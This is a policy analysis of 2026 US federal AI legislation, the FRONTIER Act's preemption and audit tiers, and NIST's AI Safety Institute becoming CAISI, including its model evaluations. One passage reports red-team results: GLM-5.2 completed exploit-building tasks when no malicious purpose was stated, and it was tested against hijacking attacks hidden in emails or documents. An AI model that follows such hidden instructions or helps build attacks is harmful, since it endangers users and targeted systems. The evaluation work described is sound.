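Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats quickly objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group complained the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". ArcaMax noted that Trahan had faced considerable criticism over preemption before the text came out.

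The draft's supporters included Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who said that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the country behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called the draft "an encouraging first step" and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

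### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had turned the part of the draft about frontier models into a separate bill, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The same four colleagues, two from each party, joined them.

The new preemption clause covers much less. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), states could not impose new requirements on AI developers for publishing information about catastrophic risks from frontier models, for outside audits or verification of their safety measures, or for reporting incidents. The sponsors were targeting SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all deal with frontier safety. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use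 AI, and set rules for their own purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

The summary gives no end date for the clause, while the June draft had a three-year limit. A state that wanted stricter audits might therefore have to wait for Congress to change the law. The word "new" is also a little misleading, because SB 53 was already in force and the sponsors plainly meant the clause to apply to it.

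The bill sorts developers by how much they spend as well as what they earn. In U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the amounts cover the previous three years:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a risk plan; yearly audit; register with the government |
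| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its plan. The continuing assessment, which only the biggest companies would face, evaluates whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate. A company could pass the audit by following a weak plan perfectly, although the government would set minimum requirements for the plans.

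The sponsors also added an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model, or its release or use, after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could challenge the order in court, and ignoring it could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. This goes well beyond the task force's 2024 recommendation to monitor open models, and it names an official who could act on the results of such monitoring.

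The sponsors presented the bill as an improvement on the draft. Peters said that comments from researchers and civil society had made it better (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, supported it but called it "not perfect" and only a first step.

Here is how the proposals compare in the task force's terms:

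| Proposal | State laws affected | How long | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws | Ten years | Moratorium |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Does not apply | Pressure through lawsuits and funding |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on model development, and others considered unduly burdensome | No set period | Ceiling |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing any AI model | Three years | Ceiling for frontier developers, moratorium for others |
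| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in the sponsors' summary | Ceiling |

None of the proposals would set the kind of federal minimum standard that the ACLU and Common Sense Media had asked for, one that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act leaves states the most room of the three congressional proposals, but they still could not add to the federal rules in the areas it covers.

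### Where Obernolte and Lieu stood

Obernolte wanted a single national standard throughout, but over time he offered more regulation of developers in exchange. In May 2025 he voted for the bill with the ten-year moratorium, which imposed no requirements on developers. A year later he was proposing audits and fines, and by July he was also proposing an emergency power to stop work on a model.

Obernolte's party leaders did not always involve him. He took no part in the attempt to add a ban to the defense bill, according to the February 2026 feature *The Hill Republican who could get deal*. Four technology-industry representatives told the reporter that his absence had made a compromise harder to reach and that they had seen little sign that the leadership was interested in his plan. His spokesman disputed that the party was excluding Obernolte from its AI strategy.

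Lieu's position is less clear. He voted against the May 2025 bill, as did every Democrat who voted, but the bill also contained tax and health provisions that Democrats opposed, so his vote is weak evidence of his view on preemption. On 4 June 2026 he publicly opposed the Great American AI Act draft within hours of its release. He was by then a co-chair of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group, whose *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

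The statement did not mention preemption or any other specific clause. Lieu and his two co-chairs wrote that many of the groups they had consulted did not think the draft could be a basis for productive discussion. Lieu may have objected to the ban on state laws, the strength of the federal duties, or Obernolte and Trahan's process. He was not among the six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. He and Obernolte had introduced H.R. 8516 together five weeks before the June draft, so they could still agree on a large AI bill as long as it left state laws alone.

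### The White House Accord and the bill in committee

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, the White House reached its own agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

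Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to a four-point plan that included independent audits and strong internal controls. A "morally binding" commitment is not enforced through fines or lawsuits. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

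A voluntary agreement can't preempt state laws, so SB 53 and the others still applied to the companies that signed. But the agreement could affect the debate in Congress. A member who opposes regulation can now say that the companies have already accepted audits, and a supporter of the FRONTIER Act can reply that, in that case, the companies should not mind a law requiring audits. Obernolte and Trahan responded on 1 October with a joint statement, carried by Targeted News Service, that described them as having written the FRONTIER Act.

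The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both sponsors sit, and to the Science Committee. It was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

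## Standards, NIST and the change from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

An outside audit of an AI company, such as the FRONTIER Act would require, is only as good as the tests the auditors use. In 2024 the task force thought such tests were often poor. Its chapter on research and standards discusses them and, on pages 64 to 75, explains how the United States develops technical standards and why the members wanted to keep that approach.

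### How the task force explained standards

A standard is a technical specification that many people agree to follow. It can set the size of a plug or the way to test a bicycle helmet. Most US standards are voluntary, but a law or a contract can make one binding. A city can copy a fire-safety standard into its building code, and a federal agency can refuse to buy software that does not meet a security standard.

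In the United States, private organizations write most standards. Engineers from companies, universities and government agencies negotiate until they broadly agree, and the government doesn't direct them. The task force wanted to keep this system. In a passage reproduced by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024), it praised a "bottom-up, rules-based, multistakeholder process in which technical merit wins the day". It warned that federal policies departing from this process could put national interests at risk. ASME's *A.I. Report Highlights Importance of U.S. Standards Leadership* also stressed the need for American leadership in international standards bodies. Both organizations have a stake in the US system, since ANSI coordinates it and ASME, an engineering society, writes standards.

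The task force's members worried about China, whose government steers its companies' work in international standards bodies much more closely than the US government does. A company benefits when a standard follows its design, because its products already comply and its rivals have to adapt.

But the members also gave an example in which the US government had hurt US participation in standards work. In May 2019 the Commerce Department restricted technology exports to the Chinese company Huawei. People exchange technical details at standards meetings, and Huawei's engineers attended many of them. US companies could not tell whether speaking there would count as an illegal export, so some held back while Huawei kept taking part. The department made an exception for standards work in 2020 and widened it in 2022.

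The task force also judged that AI standards were immature and that evaluations of AI often lacked scientific rigor. These problems are connected because standards depend on agreed ways of measuring. Engineers agree on how to measure the strength of a steel bolt, but not on how to measure whether a chatbot is honest. Even a simple exam can mislead, because the model's training data may include the questions and answers from the internet.

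If Congress made such an exam compulsory, companies would have to pass a test that measured the wrong thing. That is a good reason to begin with research and voluntary standards. But under a voluntary system, a company may skip a test because it could delay a profitable product.

The most developed guidance at the time was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 as a 2020 law required. It divides managing AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) but sets no pass mark. A hospital buying software to read scans, for example, would put someone in charge, work out whom a mistake could hurt, test the software on its own patients' scans, and decide whether and how to use it.

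### The AI Safety Institute before 2025

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023 to develop better tests, after President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department new work on testing and guidance. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute published the o1 results the day after the task force released its report.

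The report's standards chapter devotes two sentences to the AI Safety Institute. None of the recommendations in the overview mentions the institute or calls for establishing it in law.

The members almost certainly knew about the idea. In September 2024 the House Science Committee had approved Obernolte's own AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have written into law a center with much the same job. In October a coalition that included OpenAI and Anthropic had urged Congress to make the institute permanent before the end of the year. One plausible reason for the omission is that the task force's twelve Republicans would have had to endorse a body closely associated with Biden's order, which Republicans had promised to repeal.

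Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The institute remained, but no statute or presidential order now supported it, and its director left within weeks.

### What the Commerce Department changed

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This was an odd complaint about the institute because it had no regulatory power.

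Much of the work stayed the same. The center remained inside NIST, and it would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models, write guidance and coordinate with other agencies.

The department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and left it out of the new list of duties. The institute's 2024 strategy had covered risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security, while the new list is about security and international competition. The list does not mention discrimination, although the task force had supported technical standards for reducing bias.

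Lutnick added the study of foreign AI systems to the center's work, including a search for backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a system) and "malign foreign influence". The center would also track how the United States compares with its rivals, and oppose other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Two phrases in Lutnick's statement resemble the task force's. The members wanted standards to stay voluntary, and Lutnick wanted the center to help industry develop "voluntary standards". Voluntary standards had been federal policy for decades, so this match means little. The members also wanted Congress to act on demonstrable harms, and Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

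The change from harms to risks fits the broader reading of the task force's standard, in which a controlled test is enough to demonstrate a danger.

The two documents differ more on international standards. Lutnick wanted the center to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of them, while the task force wanted them chosen on technical merit and wanted the government to work with allies. Other countries' engineers may trust an American proposal less if they think its purpose is dominance.

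By late October 2026 the administration had renamed the center again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although CAISI is still the more familiar name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that other federal bodies have adopted the new term too, and that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

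### Revising the risk framework

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

The 2023 framework deals with these subjects only briefly, for example in advising organizations to have people of varied backgrounds judge an AI system's risks. False information is more prominent in NIST's July 2024 supplement on generative AI, which treats it as one of twelve risks. Cutting that material would leave companies with less guidance on a problem close to the one the task force examined in its chapter on content authenticity. The White House did not ask NIST to remove "harmful bias", so a lender could still use the framework to look for discrimination.

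The 2020 law told NIST to update the framework periodically, so the White House could request a revision without a new law. But some states use the framework in their own laws. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, expected the companies it covered to base their risk programs on the framework or an equivalent. When NIST edits its voluntary guidance, it can change what such a law requires in practice.

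### What CAISI has tested

CAISI's evaluations are probably the closest match to the task force's call for more rigor. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine results from many tests. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model gets a number for ability, θ, and every task gets a number for difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

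CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

Four of the benchmarks help to explain why CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
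|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests but was well behind on the others. Its developers may have trained it on material that resembled the public tests, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it also did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges.

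CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, published its method, and reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. These facts weigh against the suspicion that a US agency would mark down a Chinese model.

In July 2026 the center published a longer study of another Chinese open model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June, and about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

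The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to complete ten tasks that involved building attacks on known flaws in browser software and didn't say the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried got it to follow instructions hidden in an email or document.

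Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, so the refusals show only how hard it is to misuse the model by prompting it. The task force recommended this kind of monitoring for open models, but CAISI did not say what result should lead the government to act.

Some of the center's work is more political. NIST published a comparison of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking with other models on a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The AI Action Plan had called for such tests.

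US models appear in these reports mainly as points of comparison, although CAISI has good access to them. For the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested three leading US models with some of their developers' safeguards switched off. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models for security testing.

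The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) said that safety claims about AI still relied "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had picked. That overlooks CAISI's tests, but if CAISI keeps its results on a US model private, customers and legislators can't use them to check the company's claims.

CAISI has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its 600 questions have answers that could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 models Scale tested typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not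 train on them.

NIST is also building a separate testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes some disorder at the office. A new director who arrived in April 2026 was fired within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

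The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The GLM-5.2 study, which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, seems to have been the last. DualChem came later, but Scale published it.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could soften findings awkward for AI companies. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so it is hard to know how much has changed in practice. If the center published its results regularly, outsiders could at least notice when a result was missing.

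### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). He had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

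The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize any licensing requirement.

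The order does not mention CAISI. The three departments designing the system must consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, a role that ANSI (2026) noted. But the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about the designation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new system might build on CAISI's evaluations, since much of the government's expertise was there.

The NSA has a reasonable claim to this job. Testers may need classified information about weaknesses in computer systems, and Lutnick had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only. But outside researchers can't check or repeat classified tests, so such tests do little to make the public science of evaluation more rigorous.

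### The attempt to codify the center

Three weeks after the order, on 25 June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice what the American Leadership in AI Act would authorize for 2027.

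Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also supported more money. The draft Great American AI Act would also codify the center, but it ties this to overriding state laws, which is much more controversial.

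### Did the task force get what it asked for?

Commentators disagreed from the start about how much the 2025 change mattered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

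MacKenzie's view fits CAISI's testing fairly well. The center works through voluntary agreements and has examined open models. It has also used private test questions and published its methods, which addresses part of the task force's complaint about rigor. A Democratic administration could have published most of the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 studies with few changes. The view fits less well on civil rights, because the center's duties no longer include the work on bias that the task force wanted.

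The institute was also vulnerable because an administration had created it without a statute, so the next one could change its name and priorities without asking Congress. The later name change and the reported White House role show that this weakness remained.

The task force's silence is less clearly to blame. Congress does not seem to have commissioned the preemption study that the task force recommended, and it had already failed to act on Obernolte's 2024 bill and the companies' letter. One more recommendation in December 2024 would probably not have produced a law before June 2025. It might have made the change more awkward for Republicans, because twelve of their members would have signed a report in favor of the institute.

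A law would not have protected everything. Congress had required the AI Risk Management Framework by statute, and the White House still told NIST what to take out of it. But Congress could have required the center to publish its results and given its director a fixed term. Those protections would have been useful in 2026, when the center lost two directors and stopped publishing.
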